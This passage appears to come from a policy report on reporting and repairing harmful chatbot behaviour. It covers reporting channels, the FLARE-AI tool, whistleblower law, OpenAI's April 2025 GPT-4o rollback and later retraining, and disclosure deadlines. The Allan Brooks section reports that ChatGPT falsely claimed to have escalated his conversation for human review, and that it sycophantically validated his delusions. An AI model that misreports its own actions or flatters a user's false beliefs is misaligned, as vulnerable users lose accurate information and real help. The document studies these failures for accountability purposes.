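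In a study written in 2023, Rethink Priorities suggested running safety bounties either as open contests, judged by a panel using subjective criteria, or as private programs for invited, trusted testers. The companies have mostly chosen private programs. Open contests seem better suited to behavioral flaws, because a company could restrict a contest to one question and one month, which would limit the number of submissions and the cost.

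A developer could adapt the design of OpenAI's biology bounty to cases where a model endorses a user's delusions. It could write a set of simulated users, each with a false belief, and state in advance how often the model may endorse those beliefs. Researchers would earn a reward for finding ordinary conditions, such as a long history or a memory feature, under which the model exceeds that rate. The developer would keep some of the simulated users secret and rerun each entry on them, so that a researcher could not win by tailoring a conversation to one simulated user. Both sides could then check the result.

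A contest like this would do little for relatives and former partners, who have no budget for hundreds of trials.

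## Where model behavior can be reported, and what happens next

A relative who can't pay for hundreds of trials can still report a chatbot's behavior for free. The company may offer a button under each reply, a web form, an email address or a support desk. Reports can also go outside the company, to incident databases, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and regulators. Eight of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, including OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel of this kind, typically because they don't consider these problems security vulnerabilities.

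### Buttons, forms and email addresses

OpenAI tells users to report a ChatGPT conversation by tapping the thumbs-down button under a message, tapping "Select an issue" and choosing "Safety or Legal concern". Someone who stops after the first tap has only rated a reply. Users therefore press the same button to report harm and to give opinions about style, and a user whose beliefs the model keeps reinforcing has little reason to press it.

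People can use OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, to report "potential policy violations or illegal content". This works for a stranger who finds a threat in a shared conversation, but less well for a woman whose brother's chatbot agrees that the neighbors are spying on him. The chatbot's replies are probably legal, and she would have to work out which policy they violate.

OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* lists measures the company may take against a violation, such as stopping people from sharing the content, hiding a customized version of ChatGPT or removing a forum post. These measures affect what users have made or posted, but they don't change how the model responds to the next person. OpenAI's help page also says the company's Model Quality team may review reported material and add filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources, which could change how it responds.

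OpenAI's promises about replies are vague. It aims for "timely and proportionate" responses, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, which directs users in the European Union to an AI chat interface or a phone line. CISA, by contrast, suggests acknowledging a security report within two or three business days. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* form accepts complaints only about the copyright chapter of a European code of practice. In Britain, OpenAI reviews reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations designated to report harmful material, in the same way as all other reports, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page. It aims to review appeals promptly, but only people whose own content or account it has restricted can appeal.

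The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how OpenAI responds to reports and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports are a small sample, but if they were typical, the true response rate is unlikely to be above about 25 percent. Someone at OpenAI may have read the unanswered reports, but the sender can't tell.

The other developers have simpler unpaid routes. Anthropic and xAI provide an email address, Google has a feedback function and Microsoft has a researcher portal. In the bounty rules that direct people to these routes, the developers promise little about acknowledging reports, investigating them or replying. Longpre and Appel consider an email address inadequate because it doesn't let people stay in contact anonymously or help the company sort reports.

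Someone who has been harmed might go to a support desk. OpenAI uses AI extensively in its own support and wants to build help into every product, so that users don't "open a ticket". That is convenient for a forgotten password, but a ticket is useful when reporting harm because it gives the reporter a date and a number to cite later and can show which employee is responsible for the case.

### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

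In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent more than 300 hours talking with it and came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He had no history of mental illness. He stopped believing in the discovery on May 24, after describing the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, as a hypothetical. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Gemini put the odds that such a discovery was real near zero.

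Brooks first tried to report the problem through ChatGPT, which replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he asked for proof, it wrote that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

None of this was true. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole transcript with Brooks's permission. He found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, and the company confirmed that it had not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). ChatGPT also could not tell whether an automatic system had flagged the conversation (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*).

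When a distressed user demands a report, a language model can easily write, falsely, that the report has gone through, because that is a likely continuation of the conversation. It can write this whether or not the software around it can send anything. The error is especially harmful here because a user who believes a person is already reviewing the case has less reason to look for a channel that works.

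Other users besides Brooks have received false claims of this kind. Adler wrote, in an analysis partly reprinted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), that a man who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025 had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Stanford researchers examined 19 users' chat logs and found that all 19 had received messages misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience or abilities. The group is too small to show how common such messages are, and the category covers much more than false promises to escalate a complaint.

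Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He said ChatGPT had told him the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency. He described the psychological harm, warned that others might not be as lucky, and offered full transcripts.

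After an exchange with an automated screener, he received instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered about him. He asked whether anyone had read his email and asked to have it escalated to the Trust and Safety team or the legal department. In the next message, he was told that chatbots can make things up and encouraged to press thumbs-down on bad replies.

The complaint doesn't mention the advice about names and memory. It describes several automatic replies, then one from a support agent who wrote that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". This message appeared to Milton to come from a person, though it was signed without a surname. It accepts that the report is serious, but Milton's account mentions no later message about an investigation or its outcome. Brooks decided to sue after reading the reply.

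Brooks's report was strong by the standard for credible notice. It described specific behavior, came from the person harmed and offered a complete record, which most people who report flaws lack. However, nearly everything known about how OpenAI handled the report comes from Brooks's side, and staff may have passed the case on without telling him.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI had said it was "investing in improving model behavior over time", according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. It told Milton that the case was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". These statements don't explain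 why a report of psychological harm led to advice about personalization. OpenAI had not filed a defense when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. By then the suit, which includes claims of defective design and failure to warn, had become part of a coordinated proceeding in California, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

### Signals the company already had

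A less formal channel had worked better two months earlier. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI's executives received emails from users in March 2025 about strange, revelatory conversations. Chief executive Sam Altman forwarded the messages to senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that this brought the new behavior to the company's attention. A burst of similar emails is easier to notice than one message in a support queue, so the two cases are not a fair test of the channels. Still, a user shouldn't need to write to the chief executive to have a report treated as evidence about the model.

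Automatic monitoring could have caught the conversation without any report. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Adler applied classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had developed and released as part of research with MIT. They flagged about 83 percent of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages in one conversation for over-validating Brooks and 86 percent for unwavering agreement.

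The percentages suggest that OpenAI had a tool it could have used to check a report like Brooks's within minutes of receiving the transcript. But the flagging rate varied between conversations, and Adler ran the classifiers after the outcome was known, so the percentages don't show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would have flagged.

The cost of reading such reports would probably be reasonable. The complaint cites an October 2025 OpenAI report's estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of mania, psychosis or acute suicidal thinking. If one in a hundred of them, or a relative, wrote to the company each week, it would receive 5,600 reports a week. At 20 minutes each, a first reading would take about 1,870 hours, or the work of 47 full-time employees. A full investigation would take much longer, but a first reading is enough to separate reports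 of delusions from questions about account settings.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

People who get no useful answer from a developer can report elsewhere. Longpre and colleagues introduced the FLARE-AI reporting tool in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper compares 12 systems run or proposed by developers, security organizations and incident databases. The table shows what each system accepts and whether it allows anonymous reports, has a process for sharing reports with other affected organizations, and offers a path to public disclosure.

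| System | Accepts | Anonymous | Coordinates | Public disclosure | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google (AI bounty) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | No | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
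| CISA | Security incidents | No | Yes | No | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | No | Yes | No | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | No | No | Yes | 13–19 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | No | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | All three | Yes | No | Yes | 19 |
| AIAAIC | All three | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| OECD | All three | No | Yes | Yes | 29 |

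Of the 12 systems, 3 allow anonymity, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 allow coordination. OpenAI's Report Content form is the only one of the four developer forms meant for safety incidents, and the only one of the 12 systems with none of these features. Anthropic's form has all three but is designed for security vulnerabilities.

Several of the other systems are less useful than the table suggests. MITRE ATLAS accepts all incidents but concentrates on attacks against AI systems. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a reporting framework that some governments use internally, but the public can't submit reports through it. The AI Incident Database collects cases from the news, so it is little help to a family whose story no journalist has covered.

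An entry in an incident database also doesn't oblige anyone to act. OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) records Brooks's case as an incident because the system's use harmed a person's health. The entry draws on press articles published in August 2025, more than two months after Brooks confronted ChatGPT. The *New York Times* and *Indian Express* articles have the same headline, so they are probably the same story and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

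Regulators have more power over developers but don't usually resolve individual cases. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, takes complaints about almost any product and uses them to look for patterns. State attorneys general also take consumer complaints, and in their December 2025 letter they asked AI companies to set up and test complaint channels of their own.

Even experienced researchers struggle to find the right channel for a report. Many who spoke to Longpre and colleagues did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The survey also found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

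### How FLARE-AI sorts and sends a report

FLARE-AI is meant to replace many of these submissions with one. To design it, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, and 14 were academics. The rest came from security coordinators, incident databases, bounty platforms, and safety and policy groups. To balance detail against effort, they chose a form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It shows people only the questions relevant to their case.

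If Brooks had used the form, he would have answered that harm had already occurred, that someone with bad intent probably could not use the flaw, and that no child sexual abuse material was involved. Those answers describe a real-world incident rather than a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, so the form would have skipped its questions about attackers. After he selected ChatGPT, the form would have shown him OpenAI's policies to help him identify a possible violation. He could have marked the harm as psychological and chosen "unknown" for details he didn't have.

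He would have rated the severity twice, once for individuals and once for society. Academics had pointed out during the consultation that sycophancy may look minor in one conversation but become severe at scale. A reviewer who looks only at individual harm might put every report of mild flattery at the bottom of the queue.

The tool then turns the answers into a structured file that other organizations' software can read, and suggests sending it to the developer of the affected model, to CERT/CC for security vulnerabilities, and to incident databases for harm that has already occurred. Reporters can change the recipients, or download the file and send it themselves. By default the tool stores nothing, which protects reporters but means it keeps no public record of which developers responded.

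Selecting a recipient does not yet guarantee delivery. Longpre and colleagues developed the tool with CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, the OECD, the AI Incident Database, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They report that several of these organizations have committed to connect to it, but do not say which. When the demonstration version opened in July 2026, it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu and colleagues. CERT/CC is one of them. Someone who selects other recipients should send them the file directly and not assume, as Brooks mistakenly did, that the report has arrived.

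No evidence yet shows that FLARE-AI leads to more repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer terms and better file uploads. These trials show that experts can use the form, but it is still unclear whether a worried parent could. The paper leaves the tool's effects on reporting rates, sorting and coordination to future research. The design lets recipients send status updates back to reporters, which would address one of Brooks's main difficulties, but only if someone at the company reads the report and opens a case.

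### Protection for researchers

Someone who tests for harmful behavior can look like a user who is misusing the product. To find out whether a chatbot encourages a sleepless user's delusions, a researcher might run the same disturbing conversation 300 times. Under its moderation policy, OpenAI considers the severity of a violation and any repeat violations when choosing a penalty, so repeating a test carefully could make a ban more likely. A banned researcher can appeal, but OpenAI promises only that it "may reassess" the decision.

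Most safe harbor terms were written for security testing and don't clearly cover research on model behavior. Terms for this research would need to protect testers' accounts and allow testers to pose as vulnerable users and automate long conversations, perhaps up to a daily limit. The terms could reasonably forbid experiments on real users who have not agreed to take part.

A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law, such as the laws on child sexual abuse material. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on reports that involve such material.

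### Protection for employees

Employees may know about a flaw long before outsiders do, but the law protects them mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, among others. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report monthly on the investigation.

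The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes a support agent who reads an email like Brooks's. A catastrophic risk under the act must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as helping to make a biological weapon. A chatbot that harms thousands of users separately would not normally meet that test. An employee might instead rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of suspected violations of the law more generally. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the chatbot's behavior broke a law, such as a consumer protection statute, and not just that it was harmful.

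Federal protection also depends on the subject of the report. Securities law protects employees who report suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which could help if a company had misled investors about a dangerous model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would also protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no threshold of 50 victims, so an employee could argue that it covers reports about a model that repeatedly reinforces users' delusions.

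## What repairing a behavioral flaw involves

A developer that accepts a report as correct still has to change the behavior. An engineer who fixes the accounting program's login form can compare the old code with the new and confirm that the attack text no longer works. Retraining a model to flatter less adjusts weights that also produce its arithmetic, tone and refusals, so those can change too, and one good reply afterward is weak evidence that the flattery has been fixed.

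Developers can contain a flaw faster in a hosted model than in installed software, even when removing it takes months. Customers who install a program themselves may run the unpatched version for years, but a chatbot's developer can change the product for everyone within a day or so.

### Changing the system prompt

The fastest repair is to add instructions to the system prompt. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its reviewers found that the underlying model had become worse at handling some conversations about self-harm. It more often suggested substitutes for self-harm, such as drawing on the skin in red marker, which research has not shown to help, and it sometimes introduced a diagnosis the user had not mentioned.

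Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a report on pre-release tests, describes new instructions on these behaviors in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's app. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model behaved appropriately throughout in 58 percent of cases without a system prompt and 96 percent with one. The difference reflects the whole prompt, not just the new instructions.

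The new sentences made the substitutes and diagnoses less frequent but had less effect on replies that endorsed self-harm as an effective way of coping. Anthropic left that behavior for possible retraining. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, described a similar weakness and another change to the prompt that only partly corrected it.

Extra instructions can also make a model too cautious. Fable 5.1 refused no harmless questions about self-harm without a system prompt and 0.45 percent of them on claude.ai, which seems a small drawback. A more serious limitation is that changing claude.ai's prompt doesn't protect apps that other businesses have built on the same model. Anthropic encourages those businesses to add comparable safeguards, but they have to write and test the safeguards themselves.

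Testers should check a new prompt in the product that people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in ChatGPT and some through the API. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each conversation. The ChatGPT and API results differed so much that API tests alone could not show how the chatbot affects real users, yet most automated chatbot tests use only the API. The sample is small, with an average of 14 conversations per model in each setting.

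### Filters, routing and session limits

A filter is a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks or replaces a bad reply. A router sends the conversation to a different model. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon route some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, and OpenAI had found in tests that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

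A developer can redirect conversations to another model within hours if it already has a router and a detector for the problem. Building and testing the detector takes much longer. A false alarm does less damage with a router than with a filter, because the user still gets an answer. But the chatbot's manner may change mid-conversation, which will annoy someone who chose the original model for its manner.

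Testers need to check both the detector and the second model. If the detector catches 80 percent of the conversations in which the first model would feed a delusion, and the second model handles 90 percent of those well, the router prevents 72 percent of the failures. Delusions that build gradually are the hardest to catch because each message can look ordinary. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" to help its models recognize risks that become clear only over time, but they cover self-harm and harm to others, not delusions.

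A limit on session length would end a conversation after a set time or number of messages, removing the accumulated agreement that makes further agreement more likely. OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and The New York Times reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This gives some support to a limit, although unhappy people may simply use the chatbot more.

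A session limit is ordinary software, so a developer could introduce one in days. But it would also interrupt novelists and programmers, and a user in a validation spiral could open a new conversation, where the memory feature might bring back the same belief. OpenAI chose a milder measure, a reminder to take a break. A developer could test the reminder fairly by showing it to a random half of long-session users and comparing what the two groups do next.

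### The April 2025 rollback

In a rollback, the developer replaces the current model with an earlier version it has kept. OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best-documented example, because the company published two postmortems and employees later described the same events to The New York Times.

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. The company then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language.

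OpenAI's second postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told The New York Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

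OpenAI gave the testers' impressions less weight than the quantitative results. Its automated behavior tests looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so, like the bug bounties, they were poorly suited to finding a flaw that appears without an attacker.

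The release and rollback took less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday, April 25:** The release was complete. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that it "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained about the flattery. One had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.
- **Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27:** OpenAI monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
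- **Monday, April 28:** The full rollback began. It took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI's first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it thin. Willison (2025) preferred the second, published on May 2, and compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

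The second postmortem gives a more complicated cause. The update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was still an "early assessment" a week after the release. A rollback is valuable in such cases because it works before anyone understands the flaw.

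A rollback may restore a version that has the same flaw. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. The first postmortem described it as more balanced, but Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to The New York Times, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. Allan Brooks's three-week conversation began in May, after the rollback. A developer therefore has to test the restored version for the reported behavior, not just confirm that it does better than the version it replaced.

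OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned to let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

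### What OpenAI knew before the update

OpenAI had reasons for concern well before HH. The users' emails to its executives dated from March, so the problem predated the April update, and withdrawing that update was unlikely to end it. The company acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its November 2025 investigation, traces related worries back to 2020. The Replika app was then using OpenAI's technology to provide chatbot companions, and some users became dependent on them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable,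 it was foreseen".

A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. This shows that OpenAI knew of this kind of flaw and could have had a test for it ready, though it doesn't show that the company knew HH would be unusually sycophantic.

### New post-training

Retraining is the usual way to make a lasting change to the model itself. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of good and bad replies and had outside clinicians review them. It then trained the model toward the good replies and measured the result. The work took months. GPT-5, which pushed back more against delusional thinking, appeared in August 2025, five months after the March emails. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than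 GPT-4o. OpenAI released a further update on October 3.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for the October update. Clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other comparisons are with the August version of GPT-5.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
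| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Score on a difficult automated test, August and October | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The first two rows describe users, not mistakes by the model. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people, but the figures don't show how many of them received a harmful reply or were unwell before they used ChatGPT. The three groups also overlap. OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, small changes in measurement can alter the estimates considerably.

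The claimed reductions depend heavily on the method. For psychosis and mania, bad replies on the automated test fell from 73 percent of the total to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent. OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65 percent in real use. The clinicians found only 39 percent, even though they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model that should have been easier to improve on. If GPT-5 had first cut bad replies by 25 percent and the October update had cut the remainder by 65 percent, the total reduction from GPT-4o would have been about 74 percent. The clinicians rated unusually difficult conversations, which may explain part of the gap. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same definitions to train the model and to grade it, so the automated score may partly measure how well the model learned what the grader scores highly.

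OpenAI reports only the change in the rate of bad replies in real use, not the rate itself. A 65 percent fall could be from 10 percent to 3.5 percent or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm remained. The clinicians also agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. A company can use judges like these to measure improvement, but will have trouble using them to settle a dispute over a single reply.

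Retraining a model to fix one behavior can make others worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from before and after an October update that included mental health training. On a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the hallucination rate rose from 49 to 52 percent. The update may have included other changes, so the mental health training was not necessarily the cause. But a developer that tested only the repaired behavior would have missed the decline.

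Outside tests give qualified support to the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to recognize harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI had reported over 95 percent reliability in difficult long conversations, but that figure covered only suicide and self-harm. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that, in the chat interface, GPT-5 showed less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions than GPT-4o, though still a substantial amount.

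### Figures for newer models

Later reports are harder to compare with OpenAI's October figures. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI said GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on its tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's September *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly safer when the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, but includes no figures on delusions or emotional reliance.

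The mental health tests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card cover self-harm and eating disorders but not delusions. Without a system prompt, 99.3 percent of Fable 5.1's replies to single risky messages about suicide or self-harm were harmless. In longer simulated conversations, it behaved appropriately from start to finish only 60 percent of the time, or 94 percent on claude.ai. In December 2025, Anthropic had reported single-message scores of 98.6 to 99.3 percent for its models at the time. Because single-message scores were already close to perfect, they are little help in judging whether a model has improved in the conversations where it fails most.

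The 60 percent figure has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Fable 5 scored 58 percent on the same test, so Anthropic has no good evidence from this score that the newer model is better or worse. The companies also write their own conversations and grading rules, so these figures can't be used to rank Claude against ChatGPT.

### Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o

A developer can also stop offering the model. Switching it off immediately ends the behavior in the developer's own app, but developers do this last because they need a replacement and users may object. If other businesses use the model through the API, the developer has to remove it there too. A developer that has published the model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

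When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. The warmth that some users missed was closely related to the flaw that had harmed others. This flaw therefore differed from a typical software vulnerability, which customers rarely ask a company to restore.

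OpenAI then tried to contain the risk without removing the model. By late October it was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. That was a sensible compromise for users who wanted GPT-4o's style, as long as the router detected a spiral in time.

A company trying to increase usage has a commercial reason to undo part of a repair, even if the repair works. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose friendlier personalities. The New York Times reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees the same month that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

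OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about eleven months after the first emails reached its executives. The company cited declining use, not safety, so the retirement is weak evidence that a company will withdraw a popular model because it harms people.

A company that withdraws a companion-like model should probably give users notice and time to save their conversations, since sudden removal can hurt the people most attached to it. It should also test the replacement model on the conversations that led to harm, because the flaw remains if the replacement fails in the same way.

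### What a developer can promise

A developer can reasonably promise to contain a confirmed flaw within days. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the day it decided to act and finished the rollback about two days later. But it had an earlier version ready, and anyone could reproduce the flaw. For a rare flaw, the developer may spend most of those days confirming the report and may then have only a partial remedy, such as a new instruction or a router that catches some cases.

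Soon after credible notice of a flaw, a developer can commit to investigating the cause, retraining the model if necessary, and telling the reporter what it has tried and what remains. It can't honestly promise a lasting repair that soon. It can promise that the behavior's rate will fall below a stated level on a stated test, but not that the behavior will never recur.

Such a test is affordable for a large company. Suppose a model reinforces a user's delusion in 1 percent of simulated long conversations, and the developer wants to show it has cut this to 0.35 percent. It would need about 2,500 conversations before the change and 2,500 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At the $9 per long conversation assumed earlier, these would cost about $45,000, plus the cost of simulating users and grading results. The developer should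 run the test on the finished product and keep some of the conversations out of training.

The developer should also repeat the test with every new model. Anthropic had flagged in earlier system cards that its models suggested substitutes for self-harm, but this behavior became more frequent in the model it released in June 2026.

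## Deadlines after notice

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the day it decided to act, but its later retraining took months. One deadline for "fixing" a behavioral flaw would be far too long for the first step or far too short for the second. It helps to separate five clocks that could start when a developer receives credible notice:

1. to acknowledge the report
2. to contain the behavior, for example with a new instruction or a router
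3. to repair it
4. to tell a regulator
5. to tell the public

A company can meet one of these deadlines and miss the rest. By Jane Doe's account, OpenAI answered her the day after she wrote and then took no action that she could see. Very few rules set the third deadline. The fourth comes mostly from recent AI laws, and the fifth mostly from security custom.

### Security deadlines

CERT/CC's 45-day period starts when it first tries to contact the vendor, so a vendor cannot delay the deadline by ignoring the email. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the vulnerability, or later if the repair requires a change to an established technical standard. The second exception is the closest precedent in security practice for a flaw that needs retraining, because both kinds of repair are slow and extra effort can only partly speed them up.

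Google's Project Zero has long used a "90+30" system. A vendor gets 90 days to release a patch, and if it meets that deadline, customers get 30 days to install the patch before the details come out (Schneier, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). If the vendor releases a patch on day 80, the details come out on day 110. On November 3, 2026, Google Project Zero's public list of open cases, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), still showed 90-day deadlines, including one of January 28 for a fault in Apple's macOS reported on October 30. The team announced shorter embargoes that November.

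The extra 30 days for installing updates would make no sense for a hosted chatbot. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's policy, argued that a vulnerability is fixed for users only once they install the update. A hosted chatbot's users install nothing, so they get the repair as soon as the developer deploys it.

The change Willis announced is more useful for behavioral flaws. Within about a week of reporting a fault, Project Zero now publishes the company's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Outsiders then know about the deadline and can see whether the company met it.

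Security policies set separate deadlines for acknowledging a report, and these vary widely. CISA suggests two or three business days. OpenSSF's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model policy from a foundation for open-source software, allows 21 days for a response and a maximum of 90 before publication, probably because volunteers maintain much of that software. A company with a paid support team has less justification for taking that long.

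### Reports to European regulators

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most software sold in the EU. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* gives December 2027 as the deadline for full compliance, but the reporting duties started in September 2026. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

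These are the strictest deadlines in software, but a chatbot that feeds a user's delusion doesn't trigger any of them. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has exploited it. A parallel duty covers severe security incidents, which involve damage to a product's ability to protect data or functions, or the introduction of malicious code.

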